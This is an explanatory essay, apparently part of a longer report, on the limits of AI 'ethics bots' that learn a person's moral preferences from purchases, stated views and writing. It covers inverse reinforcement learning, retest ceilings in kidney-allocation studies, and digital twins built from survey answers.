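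The program also needs information about what the person believes. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred how each professional tennis player expected different serves to turn out, which was possible because the researchers could safely assume that the players wanted to win. Neither Flora's goals nor her beliefs are known in advance. If she orders the local beef because she is mistaken about its carbon footprint, a model that assumes she knows the true figures will underestimate how much she cares about the climate.

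### When people act against their own goals

So far we have assumed that the person pursues her goals sensibly, apart from some random variation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all her biases, mistakes and lapses. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both parts.

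Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function at all is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. If Flora always orders beef, for example, her orders fit each of these descriptions:

- She wants beef and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to avoid beef and always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing in particular and orders beef mechanically.

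Observing her in more situations doesn't help, because each description can be extended to cover whatever she does there. The proof even assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. This difficulty is therefore separate from the granularity and quantity problems, and it would remain if a bot had unlimited data.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that already reproduces Flora's behaviour needs only a line or two more to specify that she wants whatever she does. A realistic account must also specify when she gives in to temptation, what she forgets and how far irrelevant information sways her. It is probably longer, so a preference for simplicity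 favours the unrealistic account.

We also can't use simplicity to tell a realistic account from its exact opposite. If we reverse all of Flora's goals and how she acts on them, the two changes cancel out and her behaviour stays the same. The reversed account is hardly any longer than the original, but a bot that acted on it would try to give her everything she wanted to avoid.

The claim that any goals can fit any behaviour is a simple theorem, but the claim that realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture with evidence about human biases and the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of rationality.

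They illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. If Alice calls, she may want to win Bob's money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. We could tell which goal she had by seeing how she reached her decision. We could also tell by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

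A designer can rule out absurd explanations of Flora's conduct, such as that she always does the opposite of what she wants. That still leaves reasonable ones, such as that she thinks eating beef is wrong but orders it out of weakness, or that she sees nothing wrong with it. Any rule for choosing between these has to say which of her actions express her values and which are lapses.

### Adding assumptions about human error

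Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share some "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, so a designer would have to build some into the bot.

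Temptation regularly draws people towards whatever is tastier, cheaper or easier, so each of Flora's lapses pushes an estimate of her preferences in the same direction. A bot that made the common assumption that errors are random would expect her lapses to cancel out over time, leaving the choice she preferred as her most frequent one. With more records of a weak-willed vegetarian eating beef, such a bot would become more certain that the person approved of it.

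A better approach is to model a particular weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. In a simple version, a reward loses value according to the formula

value = reward / (1 + delay in hours).

Suppose Flora gets a reward of 4 from beef as soon as she orders it, and a reward of 6 from having chosen quinoa, which comes an hour after she orders. At noon the beef is worth 4 to her and the quinoa 6/2, or 3, so she orders beef. At eight in the morning the beef is worth 4/5, or 0.8, and the quinoa 6/6, or 1, so she would choose quinoa if the restaurant took orders in advance. A woman with no objection to beef would probably choose beef at either time.

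A bot could therefore look for choices that people make in advance to restrain themselves later, such as muting a car horn or blocking a gambling site. These seem much better evidence of moral belief than ordinary purchases. But the bot would still be assuming that Flora's morning choice expresses her real view and her noon choice is the lapse. That is plausible for lunch, but less so for a man who decides every morning to be tough on beggars and then gives money to the ones he meets every afternoon.

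The conditions under which someone makes a decision offer another clue to whether it reflects what they believe is right. O'Neill and colleagues describe a proposed monitor that would track influences on moral reasoning such as stress and lack of sleep. An ethics bot could use the same information to give less weight to decisions its owner made while exhausted. For people who are often exhausted, such as parents of small children, this might leave the bot very few decisions to rely on.

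People may also act against their values because they are still learning how to act on them. A new vegetarian may buy sweets for months before discovering that they contain gelatine. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the goals of someone whose choices are poor at first but improve. They consider people whose average shortfall shrinks towards zero, and people whose behaviour gradually approaches a nearly optimal pattern. They prove guarantees for some methods of inference and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. The guarantees depend on the person improving, and a bot can't assume that someone who acts against their values out of temptation will improve.

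### Evidence from what people say

An obvious way to find out whether Flora approves of eating beef is to ask her. If she says she thinks it is wrong but keeps giving in, that is strong evidence for weakness of will. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that an assistant could point out conflicts between a person's moral views and her actions. To do this, it would need evidence of those views other than her actions.

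Armstrong and Mindermann object that people's accounts of themselves are unreliable too. Their answers about their values can depend on the order of the questions, and most people are partly blind to their own biases. Speech is also a kind of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. Flora might say that beef is wrong because she believes it, or because she wants to impress her vegetarian friends.

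This is right in theory, but some of the assumptions a bot would need are more doubtful than others. People usually mean it when they calmly describe an act as wrong to someone they trust. It is much less safe to assume that people approve of whatever they buy. The Etzionis' golfer shows that people misreport what they do, which is a good reason to check his claims about attendance against his records, but not a good reason to ignore him if he says he ought to go more often.

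### Sen on commitment

Economists often infer preferences from choices by assuming that people choose what they prefer, an approach Paul Samuelson named revealed preference. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this assumption is often a good enough approximation, but point out that people who fail to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which applies even to people who never lapse. He distinguished two ways concern for others can affect choice. In sympathy, another person's welfare affects one's own, so helping them makes the helper feel better. In commitment, a person does something because she thinks it is right, even though she expects another option to leave her better off. Economists lose this distinction if they define preference as whatever a person chooses, but if they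 define it as what is best for her, her choices don't always reveal it.

For an ethics bot, commitment is the most valuable kind of evidence, but it can be hard to recognise. Suppose a man visits his mother every Sunday. He may enjoy the visits, he may go because her pleasure pleases him, or he may find them miserable and go because he thinks he owes it to her. His location history is the same whatever his reason, but the reason matters when his sister offers to go instead. He can stay at home if he goes only for his mother's pleasure and she would be just as happy to see her daughter, but he can't hand the visit over so easily if he believes the duty is his.

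Sen later gave an example in which good manners make choices look inconsistent. A dinner guest declines an apple when it is the last one in the basket, but takes one when there are two. If we describe her options as "an apple" and "nothing", she seems to prefer nothing the first time and an apple the second. She is following a rule against taking the last one. A bot could learn this rule only if its data included how many apples were in the basket, and purchase and browsing logs rarely include the options a person left for others.

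### Cars for other people and cars for oneself

People's stated views can also conflict with each other. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published a study of attitudes to driverless cars that would sacrifice their passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. Etzioni and Etzioni report that most respondents wanted driverless cars to behave this way as long as they were not involved themselves, but wanted their own cars to protect them at other people's expense.

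Etzioni and Etzioni cite this as a reason for manufacturers not to follow public opinion. It is as much a problem for their own proposal, because a bot would have to decide which of the two answers was the owner's moral preference. The Etzionis would leave rare crashes to chance, but the same conflict can arise in ordinary traffic. For example, a man may think drivers should let others merge and still want his own car to keep its place in the queue.

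If the bot's task is to follow moral preferences, it should probably act on his view of how drivers in general ought to behave, since that is closer to a moral judgement than his wish for an exception, which looks like self-interest. But he can override the bot, and he may switch it off if it keeps letting other cars in when he is late. A bot that followed his own driving would be easier to live with, but it would treat his convenience as a moral preference.

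His two answers may not be inconsistent. Someone can sincerely think that everyone should accept a sacrifice without thinking that he must make it alone, just as many people support higher taxes but don't send the government extra money. His moral preference would then be to let others merge if most drivers did the same. As long as most drivers don't, his record will look the same as that of someone who doesn't care. To learn that his preference is conditional, the bot would have to observe him among more considerate drivers or ask him.

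### What never enters the record

Recorded choices are an unrepresentative sample of a person's moral conduct. Paying for something nearly always creates data, while sitting with a sick friend usually creates none. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias, and unlike random error, it doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

Suppose a woman spends half her free evenings helping other people and half on herself. Her devices log 10% of the evenings she spends helping others, such as when she pays for a neighbour's taxi, and 60% of the evenings she spends on films and shopping. The share of logged evenings that she spent on others will then be

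(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14%.

More data would only increase the bot's confidence in the 14% figure. The bot could correct the figure given how often each kind of evening leaves a record, but someone would have to measure that separately, perhaps by having her keep a diary. The correction would also differ between people. A man who donates by bank card will look more generous than a man who cooks for his neighbours, even if both give up the same amount.

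Refusals are also easy to miss. Someone may turn down a job at a tobacco company, or decide not to forward a cruel joke, without leaving any record of the choice. The Etzionis' environmentalist "never buys Styrofoam cups", but someone who never gives parties may not buy them either. Not buying them is evidence of a moral preference only if she needed disposable cups and bought another kind.

Most of a person's reasoning also goes unrecorded. A woman may spend an evening deciding whether to report a colleague and then do nothing, leaving at most a search for the company's complaints procedure in her browsing history. Regret can be even more informative than reasoning, because it shows that a person rejects her own choice. In O'Neill and colleagues' example, Flora has regretted failing to consider a cook's feelings on earlier occasions like the dinner at her grandmother's. A bot relying on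 a record of what she ate on those occasions would repeat the choices she regrets.

A designer could try to fill these gaps with microphones, cameras and access to private messages. But people who know that a machine is judging their character may start acting to look good, for example by giving to a beggar in view of the camera or expressing regret aloud. Their conduct would then have much the same weakness as the questionnaire answers that the Etzionis wanted to avoid.

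## How inconsistent and changing moral judgements limit any model

If a bot asked Flora whether eating beef is wrong, her answer would probably tell it more than her restaurant bills do, but only if she would say the same thing next week. Any model of a person's moral views assumes that they stay the same for long enough to learn them. They may fail to in several ways:

- A person gives different answers to the same question on different days.
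- Her answer depends on the wording of the question or the order of the options.
- She acts on different values in different parts of her life.
- She changes her mind for good.

A bot can average out day-to-day variation in a person's moral judgements. But after a lasting change of mind, averaging would mix the person's present view with one they have given up.

### The same question on different days

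In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, they analysed the answers of 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions of 60 choices each over two weeks. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and details shuffled to make people less likely to recognise the repeats.

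Three of the six cases were easy, and people made the same choice about 99% of the time. The other three were contested. In one, the first patient would gain ten years of life, supported an elderly relative and had waited five years, while the second would gain twenty years, supported nobody and had waited three. In the contested cases, people made their own more common choice 86% to 88% of the time, though some always chose the same patient and others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six cases.

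Haste doesn't seem to explain this inconsistency. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, typically eight seconds instead of six. They were least consistent when their other answers implied that they ranked the two patients almost equally.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, found similar results. It analysed 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions, about 45 hours apart. Depending on the case, participants departed from their more common choice 6% to 20% of the time. Participants were most consistent when nearly every consideration favoured one patient.

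All these participants were members of the public judging imaginary strangers, and few had probably thought about kidney allocation before. Their views on their own diet or driving may be steadier. But people's judgements on other moral questions change too. In 2023 Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reported a study in which 288 people judged six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then again about a week later. On a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not", an average of 14% of people moved from one side of the midpoint to the other.

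They then brought 241 of these people back for a third session to find out whether those who had switched had changed their minds. If they had, their new answers should have lasted. Instead, people who had switched once were more likely to switch again. Those who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas accounted for fewer than one in five switches.

Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable, on three measures, as their answers to two questionnaires of general moral statements. A bot that stores broad values instead of specific verdicts therefore won't necessarily avoid the problem of changing judgements.

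However, instability is not the main reason that browsing records predicted moral foundations so badly. A study by Oliver Curry and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.46 for the fairness scale, one of the lowest published. Even if we use that figure to correct for unstable answers, the correlation between predicted and actual fairness scores rises only from 0.18 to about 0.27.

### The retest ceiling

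Suppose a woman has a settled answer to a moral question but departs from it with probability *q* each time someone asks, regardless of what she said before. Two of her answers will agree if she gives the settled answer both times or departs from it both times, so the rate of agreement is

(1 − *q*)² + *q*².

If her answers agree 85% of the time, *q* is about 8%, so a model that had learned her settled answer perfectly would match what she says about 92% of the time. This is the retest ceiling, the highest accuracy a model can reach given how often people change their own answers. It is higher than 85% because the model always gives her settled answer, while either of her two answers might differ from it.

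Departures also make her views harder to learn, because the bot can't tell which of her choices they are. For a preference that is evenly balanced, it needs 1/(1 − 2*q*)² times as many choices to reach the same precision:

| Agreement between two sessions | *q* | Retest ceiling | Choices needed to match 100 without departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 111 |
| 90% | 5.3% | 94.7% | 125 |
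| 85% | 8.2% | 91.8% | 143 |
| 80% | 11.3% | 88.7% | 167 |
| 70% | 18.4% | 81.6% | 250 |

We should judge a model's score against the ceiling. The small neural network that Dickerson and colleagues trained on 20 kidney decisions predicted 82% of a person's other decisions. If the ceiling for those dilemmas was 92%, the network achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over guessing.

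How to estimate the ceiling also depends on which kind of consistency a study reports. In the sacrificial dilemmas, 14% of people switched sides between sessions, which implies a ceiling of roughly 92%. The 86% to 88% that Boerstler and colleagues report for contested cases is the share of answers that match a person's more common choice, so it is already an estimate of the ceiling. That estimate is slightly too high, because this measure makes even people with no view look a little consistent. Someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would, on average, give their more common answer about 59% of the time.

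The limit applies to predicting what a person will say on one occasion. A bot designed to act on her settled view could in principle do so every time, while she would depart from it 8% of the time. This is an advantage of the bot, provided that she has a settled view and the departures are mistakes.

If a bot relied on behavioural traces, it would be hard to estimate its "noise ceiling", the highest accuracy that inconsistency in a person's choices allows, because everyday life rarely presents exactly the same choice twice. Brain researchers have a similar problem when they measure how well a model predicts neural responses. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) estimated the noise ceiling from differences between participants, because no participant saw the same item twice. An ethics bot couldn't safely use this method, because it would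 treat moral disagreement between people as inconsistency within one person.

### When there is no settled answer

The 92% figure assumes that everyone departs from a settled answer equally often. Suppose instead that 70% of people always give the same answer and the other 30% have no view and answer at random. Two sessions would still agree 85% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), but the best possible accuracy would also be only 85%, because a model could do no better than chance on the undecided 30%. The same arithmetic applies to one person who is sure about 70% of cases and has no view on the rest. The kidney studies seem to show this kind of mixture, since people were almost perfectly consistent on easy cases and varied widely on contested ones.

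An undecided person may still be consistent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without changing her mind. A bot could then choose either patient without going against her views, although the choice would matter a great deal to the patients.

Choices between closely balanced options reveal the most about how a person weighs moral considerations, but only if the point at which she would switch from one option to the other is stable. If that point changes from day to day, pooling several days' choices gives an average that may not describe her on any of those days.

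To test whether the way people make moral decisions changes between sessions, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person gave the same prediction for about 80% of pairs. For simulated people who followed fixed rules, the figure was 89%. Limited data therefore seems to account for about half of the disagreement between sessions, and changes in how people decided may account for much of the rest.

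Models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs, almost as often as two models of the same person built from different sessions. The gap would probably be wider with equal amounts of data, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used only one session each.

The formula also assumes independence. If people remember their earlier answers and repeat them, two sessions will agree more often than their views justify, and the calculated ceiling will be too high. If their departures from those views have a cause the bot can observe, such as tiredness, a model that includes the cause can exceed the ceiling. It might correctly predict that a nurse will be less patient after a night shift, but the choice to follow her rested answer would still need a justification.

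Liu and colleagues doubt that any of a person's answers can count as the true one. They describe human decisions as the product of two systems, one that relies on the learned value of an action and one that works out its likely consequences. The balance between the two shifts with experience, time and the complexity of the task. They conclude that people are never free of bias, so they can never enter their "true" values into a machine. This account fits contested cases well, but it is harder to reconcile with the 99% consistency on easy ones, where people evidently have firm views, however their brains produce them.

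### Wording and order

People can give the same answers from day to day and still contradict themselves. Suppose a man always says that drivers should let others merge, but also always says that he wants his own car to keep its place in the queue. The retest ceiling, which is the highest accuracy a model can reach given how consistently he repeats his answers, is then 100% for both questions. But his car can't do both at the same junction, and nothing about the junction determines which answer the car should follow.

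*Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies of sacrificial dilemmas with 719 people. The act that people judged more moral could change with the method of asking, for example with whether they considered two acts together or separately. Two designers of bots that learn by elicitation could therefore use equally reasonable questionnaires and give the same owner opposite profiles. Economists have found similar reversals in shopping, and purchase records have a version of the same problem. A shopper who sees caged and free-range eggs side by side compares them, while one whose corner shop stocks a single brand only decides whether to buy it.

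Most research on framing effects gives each wording to a different group, which reveals little about individuals. Suppose 60% of one group approve of an act, and 40% of another group approve after reading a different description of it. If everyone had read both descriptions, as few as 20% might have changed their answer, or everyone might have, with 60% switching from yes to no and 40% from no to yes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this criticism in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and test four framing effects by giving the same people both wordings. A bot's developer would need this design, because an effect that nearly cancels out across a population can still make an individual's profile unreliable.

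### One set of values for every pursuit?

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May's studies of children's character, published between 1928 and 1930, are the classic evidence against the Etzionis' assumption that people bring the same basic values to different pursuits. Hartshorne and May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody would find out, for example by altering their answers on a school test or keeping coins that belonged to someone else. The average correlation between a child's honesty in one kind of test and in another was only about 0.23. Children who cheated in one way on a test were much more likely to cheat in the same way on a similar one.

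With a correlation of 0.23, a child who is more honest than most in one situation has about a 57% chance of being more honest than most in another. But if every pair of tests has this correlation, the average of nine tests has a correlation of about 0.73 with the average of nine others. This supports the idea that some children are more honest than others overall, as Roger Burton argued when he re-examined the question in 1963.

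But an ethics bot has to decide particular cases, and averages are less helpful for that. Under the same assumption, the nine-test average has a correlation of 0.41 with honesty in one new situation. An unlimited number of tests would raise this only to 0.48, enough to predict the correct side of the median for a child about 66% of the time. Those tests would also have to cover many different situations, while ten thousand supermarket purchases cover only one.

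Recent studies of adults have found more consistency, but in situations that resemble each other. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024) tested 1,916 people three times over up to three years, using tasks in which people could profit by lying without incriminating themselves. The tasks and rewards varied, with some people able to lie for money and others to avoid tedious work. In most comparisons, people were strongly consistent. *Dispositional influences and intrapersonal stability of dishonest behavior* (2024) reports fairly stable dishonesty among 63 people across three tasks: spotting differences between pictures, throwing, and a test of strength.

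These results support predicting how a person will respond to one kind of temptation from how she responded to a similar one. They give less support to inferring how she drives from what she buys. Markowitz (2021) found, first with 114 people and then in separate data on 5,757, that personality predicted cheating but that its effects differed between situations designed to encourage cheating and those designed to discourage it. The bot may therefore need to learn how a trait affects behaviour in each setting, even when the trait is stable.

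All of these studies measure conduct, so the Etzionis could still be right about people's values. A child may believe that cheating is wrong everywhere but give in to temptation only on the sports field.

### Changes of mind

Moral views sometimes change suddenly. Liu and colleagues, who object that artificial moral advisors assume static values, give the example of a user who watches the video of George Floyd's murder and becomes committed to racial equality. It is unclear how this new commitment should affect her other settings, such as the weight she gives to free speech.

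The Etzionis' bot would update itself at regular intervals, but it would detect only changes in moral views that affected recorded choices. For example, someone who came to care more about racial justice might still buy the same groceries and drive the same route.

Updating the model also becomes harder once the bot is in use. If it orders the groceries and sets the car's route, most of the new records are of its own decisions. A woman who has lost interest in recycled paper will still appear to buy it every month, because the bot keeps ordering it. Only her corrections are new evidence of her preferences, and she may not bother to correct something so minor.

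Liu and colleagues think an advisor that could learn each person's changing priorities in every situation might as well count as artificial general intelligence, software with the broad abilities of a human mind. That standard is too demanding for an ethics bot, which needs to track only the choices its devices face. Some researchers also propose using language models to follow changes in a person's values. These models could detect a change that someone mentions in a message before it affects what they buy.

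Lasting changes in moral judgement may be less common than day-to-day wavering. Luttrell and Togans (2020) note in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* that attitudes tend to withstand direct challenge when people see them as moral. A bot should therefore probably not conclude from one beef dinner in a committed vegetarian's records that she has abandoned her principles.

### How far back to look

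A bot that uses only recent choices will adapt quickly when a person changes their mind, but it will have little data. Including choices from many years gives it more data, but some of that data will reflect views the person no longer holds.

To see how this works, return to the driver whose choices each give the bot a reading, typically off by two minutes, of the delay she would accept to save a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Suppose she makes one such choice a month and her true figure is rising by 0.05 minutes a month. If the bot averages the last *T* months, its expected squared error is approximately

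4/*T* + (0.025*T*)².

The first part is random error, which shrinks as readings accumulate. The second arises because the average is out of date, since it reflects her views at the midpoint of the window.

| Months of data | Random error | Error from old views | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| 15 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 36 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 0.07 | 2.25 | 2.32 |

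The best window is about 15 months, and five years of data would be worse than three months. If she made such a choice only once a year, the best window would be about 34 months, which contains fewer than three choices. The error would then be about 2.1, roughly twice the error from using the group's average in the earlier pooling example instead of her own choices. When people change their minds, the bot has even less usable data, and for rare choices it depends even more on other people's values.

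No single time window suits everyone, either. Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session's answers and tested them on later sessions. For the 153 least consistent people, errors increased with the number of questions answered since training in three of four comparisons. The increases were smaller for everyone else. Overall, models trained on an individual's answers made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the least consistent people than for the most consistent. Part of this gap follows by definition, because the researchers had grouped people by how much their answers and fitted models varied.

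Over the sessions, even the consistent people relied more and more on the feature of the patients that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest two explanations. Participants may have become tired and taken a shortcut, in which case a bot should prefer their early answers. Or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case it should prefer the later ones. It's impossible to tell from the choices alone which happened, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

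The available technical remedies for inconsistent choices conflict with each other. One method gives more weight to recent choices, which suits a person whose views are developing. Another discounts surprising choices as probable errors, which suits a person who merely wavers. If a vegetarian orders beef for the first time in ten years, the first method gives that order extra weight, while the second largely discounts it.

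When a person makes a choice often, a bot can eventually tell whether their behaviour has changed or is just inconsistent. If a woman who used to eat meat at half her dinners goes without it ten times in a row, that is very unlikely to be chance, and a bot could reasonably disregard her earlier dinners. It would need more time to learn whether she had become a vegetarian or was giving up meat for Lent.

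## Language models built from a person's writing, interviews and survey answers

If the woman who stopped eating meat had messaged a friend that she was giving it up for Lent, a bot with access to the message could have learned her reason without waiting to see what she did next. A sentence can include a reason, an exception and an end date, none of which appear on a grocery receipt. Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, can process such sentences directly. Several research groups have therefore tried to build models that answer questions as a particular person would.

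### Three ways to fit a model to one person

Suppose Flora messaged a friend that she no longer buys chicken but ate her grandmother's because her grandmother had been cooking since six o'clock. A colleague's father has made her a lamb stew, and a bot has to predict whether she would think eating it is right. A developer could adapt a language model to Flora through fine-tuning, retrieval or a written profile.

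Fine-tuning continues the model's training on Flora's own texts. The software goes through them word by word, checks how probable the model made each word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those words more probable. In symbols, it reduces the average of

−log P(next word | the words before it).

Training gives each word the same weight. If Flora has written 100,000 words and 200 of them concern eating animals, those 200 make up 0.2% of the training material. The model learns how she spells, jokes and arranges to meet people from the rest, so it may imitate her style well before it can predict her moral judgments.

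Retrieval doesn't change the model. Software converts the new question and each of Flora's messages into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then copies the few messages closest to the question into the prompt, which is the text the model receives. The search may miss the message about her grandmother and return three about lamb recipes instead.

A person or another model summarises Flora's texts or answers in a written profile, which goes into every prompt. Given the profile "Avoids meat out of concern for animals", the model would probably predict that she would refuse the stew. Adding that she eats what people have cooked specially for her would probably change the prediction.

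| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All of Flora's messages during training, then only the question about the stew | A verdict in her style, with no indication of which messages shaped it |
| Retrieval | The question and the few messages closest to it in meaning | A verdict that Flora can check against those messages |
| Written profile | The question and a summary of her values | A verdict that Flora can check against the summary |

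All three have an advantage over the weighted choice model, whose designer had to list "the host would be hurt" as a feature in advance. A language model can find that consideration in Flora's message, and its training text covers enough about guests and hosts for it to connect a grandmother with a colleague's father. But Flora made her exception for someone she loves, and her message doesn't show whether she would make it for a man she has just met. The model has to infer that from other people's writing.

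### A proposal for models that follow changing values

The artificial moral advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu proposed in 2017 would take its moral criteria from the user. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), including Savulescu, object that such an advisor works from fixed inputs, although experience and context change what people value. They accept much of Liu and colleagues' earlier criticism of the proposal.

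Their alternative is iSAGE, short for "individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics", a language model fine-tuned on information about one person. The user would choose the texts, which might include reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, questionnaire answers and transcripts of conversations about dilemmas. The developers could add behavioural data and connect the system to the user's email, calendar and bank account. When asked for advice, it would describe what kind of person makes the choices the user has made, which values such a person puts first, and what that person would probably do now. It would also give its reasons and degree of confidence.

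Giubilini and colleagues base their argument for iSAGE on the view that people learn their values by noticing what they have done, as well as by looking inward. A friend can learn a person's values in the same way, and sometimes notices patterns that the person has missed. People also remember their past choices in a self-serving way, which documents could correct. Choices help to form values too. An environmentalist whose family lives a long flight away may not know whether the environment or seeing her family matters more to her until she has decided whether to fly. A model that kept learning from her record could then pick up values that she did not have when she set it up.

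Even if people learn about themselves this way, a model may not be able to do the same from the records it has. Giubilini and colleagues give the example of Alex, who cares deeply about family but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE would detect from her calendar and email that she was visiting her parents less often. It would report a gap between her values and her conduct, and also that family had become less important to her over the past year than her career. But the dates of her visits don't show whether she values her family as much as ever and is failing to act on it, or has changed her mind.

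This matters less for iSAGE than for an ethics bot, because Alex can reject iSAGE's output and may learn something by doing so. A bot that acted on the second explanation would simply stop booking her trips home. Giubilini and colleagues also mention the danger that even an advisor's forecasts of someone's future character could become self-fulfilling.

Nobody had tested any of this when they wrote, and they call their contribution "theoretical only". They leave open which kinds of input best capture moral values. The studies they cite show related abilities, such as adapting investment advice to a user's profile. In one study, a model judging people's preferences from short descriptions was right more than 80% of the time when it was highly confident. They also mention a model trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett that gave convincing answers in his style. But Dennett published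 arguments for his opinions for decades, whereas most people mainly write everyday messages, such as plans to meet.

### Agents built from interviews

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues used transcripts of two-hour interviews to build "generative agents" modelled on more than 1,000 people. The agents then predicted how the interviewees would answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents reached a relative accuracy of 85%.

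As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, the researchers got the 85% figure by dividing each agent's accuracy by how often the interviewee gave the same answers two weeks later. It is therefore not the share of answers that the agents got right. If a woman repeats 80% of her answers and her agent matches 68% of them, the agent's score is 68/80, or 85%. A score of 100% would mean that the agent matched her answers as often as she repeated them.

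Peng and colleagues note that the transcripts are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews covered the survey's topics. If a man spends ten minutes of his interview on abortion, an agent that gets his survey answer on abortion right has found it in the transcript. They also note that Park and colleagues calculated correlations across questions for each person. Such a correlation can be high even if the agent captures nothing specific to that person, as with the value scores in Yun and colleagues' study. To find out whether an agent can tell people apart, researchers have to calculate the correlation across people for each question.

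For an ethics bot, the input matters as much as the score. An interviewee can explain why she left a church or stopped speaking to her brother, and an interviewer can ask what she meant. If the 85% score holds up, it is evidence for learning people's preferences by asking them. It doesn't show how well an agent would do if it were built from the same woman's browsing history, which contains no explanations and which she didn't produce to describe herself.

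### Digital twins and the Twin-2K-500 data

Researchers call a model built to answer as one real person a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset, made twins much easier to study. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions, given over four sessions that took about two hours and 25 minutes in all. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and risk, and responses to classic experiments. Twins built from these answers matched 72% of each person's answers to held-back questions. That is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own answers on a retest, which implies that people repeated their answers about 82% of the time.

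Peng and colleagues compared the twins with a model that had only demographic data, which the first test had not done. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. Only some of the outcomes were moral, because the topics included luxury goods and creativity as well as privacy, fairness and politics. Each twin, a copy of GPT-4.1 with the person's earlier answers in its prompt, answered the same new questions as that person.

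To calculate accuracy, they divided the average error by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from one. The table shows this converted to points on a seven-point scale.

| Information about the person in the prompt | Average miss, in points | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All answers to more than 500 questions | 1.51 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 1.52 | 0.145 |
| None | 1.60 | 0.080 |
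| Random answers, without a model | 2.23 | 0.001 |

Giving a model hundreds of a person's answers reduced its average error by less than a tenth of a point compared with a model that had no information about the person. The error was not significantly different from that of a model given only demographic facts. The answers did improve the correlation, to 0.197. Under the same assumptions as before, a model with that correlation would place a person on the correct side of the median about 56% of the time, compared with 55% using demographics alone.

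The two measures differ because twins can rank people correctly and still get their scores wrong. Suppose two people rate how wrong it is to leave an engine running, and answer 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might predict 3 for both, while their twins predict 3 and 5. The twins get the order right, but their predictions are each off by one point, like the demographic model's. If the bot turns off the engine for anyone with a predicted rating of at least 3, either model would lead it to turn off the first person's engine, which that person doesn't want.

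The twins were no better at representing the whole group. Their average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error expected from asking only ten people.

This test is harder than the one in the browsing study. Kalimeri and colleagues trained random forests to predict answers to a moral questionnaire, using thousands of people's answers to the same questionnaire, but the twins had no example answers to the questions they were tested on. An ethics bot would often lack example answers too, because each new device brings decisions that its developers have no data on.

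Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. None did better overall than plain GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.232. Later models may get more out of the same answers, but greater general ability did not improve the overall result in this comparison.

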